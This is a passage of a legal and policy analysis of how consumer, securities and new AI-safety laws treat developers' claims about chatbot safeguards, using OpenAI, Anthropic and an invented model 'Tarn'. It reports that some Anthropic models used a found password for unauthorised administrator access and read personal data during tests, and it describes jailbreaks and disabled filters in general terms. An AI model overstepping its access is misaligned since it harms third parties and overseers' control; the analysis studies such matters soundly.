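OpenAI will probably argue that some of its statements are puffery. That defense should work for "core to our mission", and perhaps for Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The line about teenagers is more specific. "Helps keep" is a weaker claim than "keeps", so one injured teenager doesn't prove it false. But "by default" implies that the protections work without anyone switching them on, and Florida alleges that the parental controls have to be switched on. If OpenAI can show that other protections start automatically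 for users it believes are minors, the sentence may be accurate, though a parent could still take it to mean more.

OpenAI could also point to limitations it has published. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. Florida quotes that warning as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger and sold the product anyway. The warning does help show that OpenAI knew, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the problem. It should not help either side much, because it describes an older model than the one Raine used, and few parents read technical reports, so it can't correct the impression they got from an advertisement.

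Causation is a stronger defence against claims for damages and fraud than against claims for deception penalties. To win damages, Florida must connect OpenAI's conduct to particular injuries, and OpenAI can argue that a gunman's own decision caused the deaths. The fraud claim also requires proof that people relied on what OpenAI said, which will be hard to show for a LinkedIn post that most teenagers and many parents never saw. A state seeking penalties for deception generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

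The strength of OpenAI's free speech defense depends on the remedy the states seek. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising, so OpenAI would struggle to use it to defend a false safety claim. OpenAI could more easily challenge an order that dictated what ChatGPT may discuss or barred the company from developing a model. Such an order would also go far beyond what a court normally needs to do to stop a false advertisement, so the states will probably have to justify it through their nuisance and unfairness claims.

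OpenAI may also argue that federal law overrides the states' claims. It could cite the federal children's privacy law, which limits inconsistent state rules, or the law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The second law fits poorly because ChatGPT writes its own answers and OpenAI wrote its own advertisements. OpenAI could also use the FTC's July proposal to argue against orders that would change ChatGPT's answers, but the proposal is no reason to stop a state from punishing a false claim about safeguards.

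The only ruling so far appears to be about which court should hear Florida's case. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back to state court in September. Florida had prepared for this by disclaiming all federal claims and citing the children's privacy law only to show that a practice was unfair under Florida law. The ruling doesn't establish that OpenAI deceived anyone, and OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats some of the claims.

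States often prefer their own courts. Stanton (2026) reports in *Nebraska Joins Lawsuit Accusing OpenAI of Harming Children* that Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wants the state's residents to help decide what harm OpenAI caused. A local jury might interpret "safe by default" more like a parent than an engineer.

### Proving that a refusal claim was deceptive

If OpenAI had advertised that "ChatGPT refuses to help people plan violence", a state would first have to show whether reasonable consumers thought the claim covered only people who ask openly or also people who use jailbreaks, as with the similar claim about Tarn. A jailbreak would contradict the claim only if consumers thought it covered both.

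The state would then need evidence of how often ChatGPT failed, from a large test or a sample of OpenAI's own records. A list of tragedies can disprove the claim that ChatGPT never helps, but not the claim that it almost always refuses. If people openly asked for such help 100,000 times and ChatGPT refused 99.9% of the requests, it would still have helped 100 times, which is more than all the cases Florida describes.

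The evidence must also match the product and date of the claim. Florida's lawyers viewed the LinkedIn post in June 2026, but many of the conversations they cite took place in 2025 with GPT-4o. OpenAI could say it had fixed the problem by the time it made the claim. The state would have to test the version customers used when they saw the advertisement, or show that OpenAI had made the same claim earlier.

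To win penalties in Florida, the state must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that the claim was misleading. Red-teaming reports would be the obvious place to look for evidence. OpenAI knew in April 2026 that AISI had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, because OpenAI published the result. After that, an advertisement promising that the model would refuse every hacking request would have been hard to defend, even if OpenAI had fixed that jailbreak.

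Damages would be the hardest part. The victim of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken chatbot may never have used the chatbot or seen its advertisements. A state could still seek penalties on behalf of the customers who were misled. But the victim would probably need a different claim, such as negligence, and would have to prove that the attacker couldn't have done the same damage without the chatbot.

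## Anthropic's share prospectus and securities law

Customers who believed an overclaim about a chatbot's safeguards may struggle to prove that it cost them anything, but investors can use the share price as evidence. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic (2026) had expected to price the shares at $70 to $78. Buyers in the offering paid $83, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI has delayed its own offering, probably until next year (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*).

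Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is the prospectus, which gives buyers a description of the business and its risks. Companies face much stricter liability for a false statement in a prospectus than for the same words in an advertisement.

### What Anthropic told investors about misuse

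Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, eight days before it launched Fable 5. It published the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on October 26 and amended it three times before the share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the early-November amendment added text on AI safety. A notice on the registration statement's cover warns that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate.

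Anthropic warned investors that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. It wrote that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities" and that other misuse, "including in the domain of biology, could result in even greater harm" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The prospectus's sentence about cyberattacks describes real events but refers to AI in general. In September, Anthropic had reported blocking people who tried to use its own models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. An investor who read only the sentence in the prospectus might have assumed that the attackers used a competitor's model.

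The prospectus's warning about biology is about the future, but a safeguard failure that could have allowed serious biological harm had already happened. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million contractor chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The prospectus was therefore right to treat the harm itself as something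 that hadn't happened.

Anthropic's technical reports can also be more specific about weaknesses. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes a February report in which the company found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in some settings where they operate a computer. The models had knowingly given small amounts of help with chemical weapons. An investor could learn from that report which models were more susceptible to misuse and in what settings.

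The prospectus plainly describes at least one failure, though it involves the models' own behaviour rather than misuse. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic could describe a serious jailbreak just as plainly.

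Anthropic gave investors a general warning that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In June it had told customers that Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. Both statements can be true, but customers got a more encouraging picture than investors did.

Anthropic has warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which affects who would pay if its safeguards failed. The company also admitted that its current insurance policies may not be sufficient, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It has promised some indemnities (payments to cover other people's losses) with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be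 too big*. Shareholders would bear whatever the insurers didn't pay, up to the full value of their shares. Sellers also found that the FTC had sent Anthropic an investigative demand, which is an order to provide information, not an accusation.

### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Investors have two main ways to sue over a misleading statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling any security.

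| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as of the day it took effect | Any statement that investors could be expected to rely on, which can include blog posts and system cards |
| Who can sue | People who bought shares sold under that registration statement | People who bought or sold the security |
| Intent | The company is liable even for an innocent mistake; directors and underwriters can escape by proving that they took reasonable care | The investor must prove that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless |
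| Reliance | Usually not required | Required, though courts presume it for shares that trade in an efficient market |
| Cause of the loss | The defendant must prove that something else caused it | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it |

The rule on innocent mistakes could matter a great deal for safeguards, because they can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a prospectus might state that classifiers screen every conversation when a forgotten setting has switched them off for one group of users. If the error is material, the company is liable under Section 11 even if none of its employees knew. To avoid liability, the directors and the banks that sold the shares would have to show that they had investigated reasonably, which could include asking to see red-teaming results.

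Under both laws, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. Safeguard failures are more likely to meet that test at Anthropic than at most companies. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand and told investors to look for disclosures about material AI safety incidents. After the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed to the risk of the government shutting down the company's products.

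Section 11 limits what investors can recover by measuring losses from the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Someone who bought Anthropic at $111.50 and sued when the shares stood at $60 could claim at most $23 a share, based on the $83 offering price, although they had lost $51.50. The buyer must also show that the shares came from the offering. That gets harder once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares on the same market, as the Supreme Court case *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) showed.

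Investors can't recover damages for a misleading statement that lost them no money. Anthropic revealed its pause on general releases less than two weeks after the IPO, so an investor might ask how much the company already knew about the shortcomings of its misuse classifiers when it sold the shares. But the share price rose on the news, so even an investor who could show that the prospectus should have mentioned those shortcomings would have trouble claiming a loss from the omission.

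Intent is the deciding issue in most Rule 10b-5 cases. A complaint must set out facts that suggest intent at least as strongly as they suggest an innocent explanation. A red-teaming report that reached the chief executive the day before an interview about "unbroken" safeguards would probably be enough, while a report that never left the engineering team might not be. The SEC can also enforce the rule, without showing that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. It must still prove intent or recklessness, although another law lets it bring some claims about share offerings by proving only negligence.

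### Opinions and silence

Developers often present claims about safeguards as opinions. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we believe our safeguards greatly reduce risk" from universal jailbreaks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court decided when a statement of opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks.

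The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead by omission, because investors assume a company has a reasonable basis for its opinion. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice, investors would have had good reason to feel deceived. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer whose senior colleagues all disagreed.

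By that standard, Anthropic's 2025 opinion looks fairly safe. A reader would assume that the company had tested its safeguards, and it had. It also disclosed in the same report that testers had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". But its next claim, that it had effective fixes for all of them, is largely a statement of fact. If one of the fixes didn't work, Anthropic's sincere belief would be no defence under Section 11, although it could still defeat a claim under Rule 10b-5.

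In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company doesn't break the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements just by saying nothing, but does break it by telling a half-truth. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and investors complained that it hadn't told them how a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel could reduce demand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert.

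A developer that publishes nothing about jailbreaks therefore faces little risk under this part of Rule 10b-5. But if it announces that "experts attacked Tarn for 1,000 hours" and leaves out that they succeeded, it has told a half-truth. The decision gives companies a reason to publish less about their tests. For prospectuses, however, Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require. Those rules require companies to disclose the main risks of the investment and known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their results.

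### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company that warns something could happen may be telling a half-truth if it already has. In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. Google fixed it without disclosing it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors to sue over those reports. It held that fixing the bug didn't make it immaterial, because Google's business depends on users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer that has blocked a serious jailbreak may still need to disclose it.

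The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that people could misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse hadn't yet hurt its business when it gave the warning, but the court let the investors' claim go ahead. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without a decision, so the ruling stands. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over similar warnings.

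These rulings would be relevant if investors challenged Anthropic's warning about biology, but Anthropic would have a good defence because it had publicly disclosed the contractor failure two months before it published the prospectus. A company that had kept such a failure secret would have a much weaker defence.

SpaceX, which now owns Grok, went public in June. Gizmodo reports that its prospectus mentioned Grok's brashness. Investors would not learn from a warning about brashness alone that users had already made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, or that regulators were investigating. Anthropic's warnings about malware and biology at least name the kinds of misuse involved.

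### SEC v. SolarWinds

The nearest precedent on security claims is the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps businesses and government agencies run their networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, and its shares fell by about 25% in two days. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024.

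| What SolarWinds published | Ruling | Similar statement by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A "Security Statement" on its website, describing its password rules and limits on staff access | The claim could proceed | A system card stating which requests the classifiers screen |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security | Dismissed as puffery | "Safety is core to our mission" |
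| Warnings in SEC filings before the attack | Dismissed | "Attackers may get round our safeguards" |
| Filings in the days after the attack | Dismissed | A first statement about a reported jailbreak |

SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers, but the judge let the fraud claim proceed because the statement was on a public web page and investors could consider it along with everything else they knew. A system card, or a web page that reassures business customers, could lead to a securities case in the same way.

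In the statement, SolarWinds claimed that it was already limiting employees to the access they needed for their jobs and enforcing strong passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had routinely given many employees administrator rights and had used "solarwinds123" as a password. Anyone with access to the company's records could check those claims, unlike a general promise to take security seriously. An AI developer that says it runs a classifier on every request is also making a checkable claim.

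The judge accepted the risk warnings because SolarWinds had described the danger of a cyberattack in stark terms. He didn't require the company to list its weaknesses, partly because the details could have helped attackers. An AI developer could use this reasoning to justify keeping a jailbreak prompt secret, but not claiming that no jailbreak exists. The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020, but the judge found that what the company understood at the time didn't require an update. Google's position was worse because its memo showed that it understood the bug's importance.

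No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds and the SEC settled in principle in July 2025, and on November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently, without payment. It said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The agency's leadership had changed that January. Two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had objected in October 2024 when the SEC fined four companies for how they described their breaches in the same hacking campaign. One of the four, Unisys, paid $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions.

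The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and at that stage the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. The SEC may not bring another such case soon, but private investors can sue without its permission, and SolarWinds had separately agreed to pay its shareholders $26 million.

### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has also brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, often called AI washing. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, which it didn't. In January 2025, the SEC acted against Presto Automation, whose voice system took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. Three months later, the SEC sued the founder of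 Nate, a private company with a shopping app, for allegedly claiming automation rates above 90% while contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

All of these companies exaggerated what their AI could do, and none of the cases was about misuse. But a developer that tells investors its classifiers block 99% of attacks is making a claim much like Nate's, because the developer could check the number in its own records. The Nate case also shows that a private company can face a fraud claim over what it tells venture capital investors.

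### "Jailbreaks could occur"

Suppose that in March an outside tester shows the maker of Tarn a universal jailbreak that gets Tarn to write working ransomware. Engineers block the tester's prompts, but find in May that a reworded version still works. In June the company sells shares at $40, and its prospectus includes the warning "Jailbreaks could occur and could harm our reputation." In September a criminal gang uses the jailbreak, newspapers report that the tester told the company about it in March, and the shares fall to $30.

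AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so the company would argue that reasonable investors already assumed Tarn had one and were not misled by the warning. That argument would probably defeat a claim over an ordinary jailbreak. But investors didn't know that this jailbreak produced working ransomware or that the company had tried and failed to fix it. Under the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, "could occur" was probably a half-truth.

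The investors would also have to show that the jailbreak was material. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its size. Suppose Tarn earns $12 billion a year and managers saw a 10% chance that the jailbreak would lead to a two-month suspension. The suspension would lose Tarn $2 billion in revenue, so the expected loss was $200 million, or 1.7% of annual revenue. A court wouldn't look only at this average, because a 10% chance of losing $2 billion could matter to investors, especially if large customers had chosen Tarn for its safety.

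Under Section 11, investors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering could claim $1,000 if the price fell by $10 a share. If the company proved that a general fall in AI shares accounted for $6 of that drop, the claim would shrink to $400.

A Rule 10b-5 claim would depend on who knew about the jailbreak. It would probably fail if the executives who approved the prospectus had never heard of it, but would be much stronger if the head of security had briefed the chief executive in May. The company could have avoided most of this legal risk, without publishing the prompt, by writing, "In March a tester found a way to obtain ransomware from Tarn, and we have not fully blocked it."

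### Whether long warnings inform anyone

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills. A company can bury an important weakness among hundreds of routine warnings, then argue after a failure that it had told investors everything. The SolarWinds ruling gives this concern some support, because stark but general warnings protected SolarWinds.

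*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examined the filing closely and concluded that such documents are mostly repetitious boilerplate, but that the important parts still matter. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mainly about threats to humanity's survival. Investors don't all need to read the important parts if journalists and analysts do. Mills reported the four models' break-ins in a short article on the day Anthropic published the filing, so anyone could learn about them there.

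Specific warnings seem to be more useful than general ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors. The Alphabet and Facebook rulings give companies a reason to be specific, because a general warning gives much less protection once the event has happened. No comparable rule stops a company from including a specific warning among 60,000 other words.

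Candid disclosure also carries legal risk. An article on The State of AI argued in September that if Anthropic described the risks as its own staff do, it would give every plaintiff's lawyer a damaging document. The four nonprofits' lawyers used the insurance warning against Anthropic seventeen days after it published the prospectus. The same warning helps Anthropic against shareholders, though, because they can hardly claim that the company hid the risk.

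Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors. Longer or clearer risk factors wouldn't fully answer this objection, because securities law protects people only as investors. A hospital that loses its files to ransomware written by a jailbroken chatbot has no claim under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5 for the damage.

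## False-statement rules for AI developers in California, New York and the EU

Consumer and securities laws mainly protect people who have bought something. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws for AI developers that can make a false statement about a dangerous model unlawful even if no customer or investor lost money. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that mislead it.

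### What SB 53 forbids

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

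Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they may not make such statements about whether they follow it.

The ban covers advertisements, interviews and sales emails as well as formal reports. Its wording doesn't require the state to show that anyone relied on the statement. The law doesn't define "materially", so a court would probably ask, as in consumer and securities cases, whether the error could have affected somebody's decision. The court would then have to determine whose decision matters, because the ban doesn't specify whom it protects.

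The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a marketing manager writes, and sincerely believes, that nobody has broken the biology classifiers of Tarn, the invented assistant. If the company's red team had reported a jailbreak a month earlier, and the manager could have found out by sending one email, the company would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. SB 53 is therefore more lenient than Section 11, which makes a company liable for innocent mistakes in its prospectus, but stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or recklessness.

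An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exception among several changes that weakened the bill before it passed. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Tarn's maker, with the $12 billion a year from the earlier example, would take in $1 million about every 44 minutes. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted each repetition of a claim separately, but the law has no rule for counting violations.

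SB 53's ban on false statements applies to all frontier developers, but the law sets penalties only for large ones. The attorney general might be able to sue smaller developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

### Which jailbreak claims the ban covers

A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

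- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to six claims about Tarn.

| Claim | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
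| "Tarn won't help anyone make a virus deadlier" | Yes | Expert help with a biological weapon could kill more than 50 people |
| "Nobody can set Tarn's agents loose on a power grid" | Yes | The agents would attack without human oversight, and the damage could exceed $1 billion |
| "Tarn refuses to write ransomware" | Mostly not | A criminal who directs the attack provides human oversight |
| "Tarn won't explain how to build a pipe bomb" | No | Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons |
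| "Tarn can't undress people in photos" | No | Image abuse is not one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| "Tarn won't help a teenager plan self-harm" | No | Self-harm is not on the list either, and each incident usually harms one person |

If a gang jailbreaks Tarn, gets working ransomware from it and shuts down enough hospitals to cause $2 billion in damage, Tarn's conduct probably falls outside the definition, because it wrote the ransomware but didn't carry out the attack. If the gang instead gives a jailbroken Tarn agent a list of hospitals and leaves it to attack them overnight, the agent's conduct probably falls within the definition. Many real attacks will be somewhere in between, and SB 53 doesn't specify how much supervision is "meaningful". Amazon's researchers directed Fable 5 step by step when they got it to "fix this code", so an attack run that way would probably not count.

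The ban therefore applies most clearly to biology, where AISI found safeguards strongest, and leaves out many other topics where jailbreaks are easier. It also leaves out the image abuse on Grok and most of the conversations in the states' cases against OpenAI.

A claim that names no particular harm, such as "Tarn's safeguards are robust", is harder to classify. The attorney general could argue that the claim covers safeguards against biological weapons too and is therefore about managing catastrophic risk. The company would probably reply that the claim is puffery.

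SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. A jailbreak that only gets Tarn to repeat a textbook's account of anthrax poses no catastrophic risk under this law. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that powers chatbots. The exclusion therefore wouldn't cover a risk just because weaker AI models could find the same flaws, which was Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June.

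### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI already treated its recent models as having "High" capability in biology, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), but this was the first it also rated "High" in cybersecurity.

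*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released a model apparently without these safeguards in place.

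OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

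The Midas Project responded that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The dispute is about safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, but the same rules would apply if a developer promised in its framework to test its classifiers against jailbreaks and then skipped the tests. SB 53 penalises both failing to follow the framework and making misleading statements about following it, but the good-faith exception covers only the statements. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse its claim to have complied, but not the missing safeguards.

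SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A promise of "safeguards we consider appropriate" is hard to break, but a company that promises 500 hours of expert attacks on its classifiers breaks its promise if it does any fewer. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the requirements a low floor that requires a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

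California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding appears to have followed. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but hadn't done so.

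At the end of September, California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena was part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The office's November complaint against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53 in its heading. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet tested SB 53's ban on false statements in court.

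### Whether the ban rewards silence

A company can avoid making a misleading statement by saying nothing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. If a journalist asks Tarn's head of safety whether the model could help someone make a weapon, the company's lawyers will probably prefer "no comment" to an honest guess. A company could also break the ban by exaggerating its model's danger to get attention.

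The good-faith exception should reduce this effect, since an honest and reasonable guess is lawful even if it turns out wrong. But a cautious lawyer may advise silence, because the company would have to defend the guess later.

SB 53 also limits what a company can leave out. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Omitting required information carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement, and the ban on misleading statements applies to how the company describes the information it includes.

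For example, Tarn's maker must say something about its biology assessment when it releases a new version. If it wrote that outside experts "took part in testing" but omitted that they had found a universal jailbreak, that would be a half-truth the attorney general could challenge. The company doesn't have to repeat the disclosure in its advertisements or discuss the subject in interviews.

The publication duties have other gaps. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic information, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and don't have to summarise their risk assessments. Any developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe and justify each redaction, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general could compare that version with the developer's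 public claims.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a jailbreak alone isn't one. If a tester gets usable bioweapon instructions from Tarn and nobody is harmed, the company doesn't have to report it. According to the Assembly's analysis, the final bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents either, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considers this a mistake. The ban on false statements doesn't require actual harm, because a claim can be about a catastrophic risk before any catastrophe has happened.

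A false-statement rule also can't be enforced until someone discovers that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving public bodies the power to check their claims, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A company's summary of a classifier test is hard to check without access to the test, and SB 53 gives the state no automatic right to repeat the test.

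Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who tell the attorney general about suspected violations, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a red-teamer who sees a false claim about biology classifiers but not a salesperson whose manager tells them to repeat it, though California's general whistleblower law may protect the salesperson.

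### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which bring the law much closer to California's, on March 27, 2026.

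The amended law imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that repeated an overstated claim after losing one case could therefore pay up to three times the maximum in California. New York's attorney general can seek the penalties.

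New York's amended RAISE Act borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53, apparently including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If so, claims about image abuse and self-harm would fall outside New York's ban, just as they fall outside California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York may also produce more detailed rules, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For example, if the office required developers to publish how long testers took to break a safeguard, a company would find it harder to hide a poor result in a vague summary. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California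 and New York.

### Misleading the European Commission

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Act contains no general ban on false public statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Tarn's maker, the maximum would be $360 million, or 360 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

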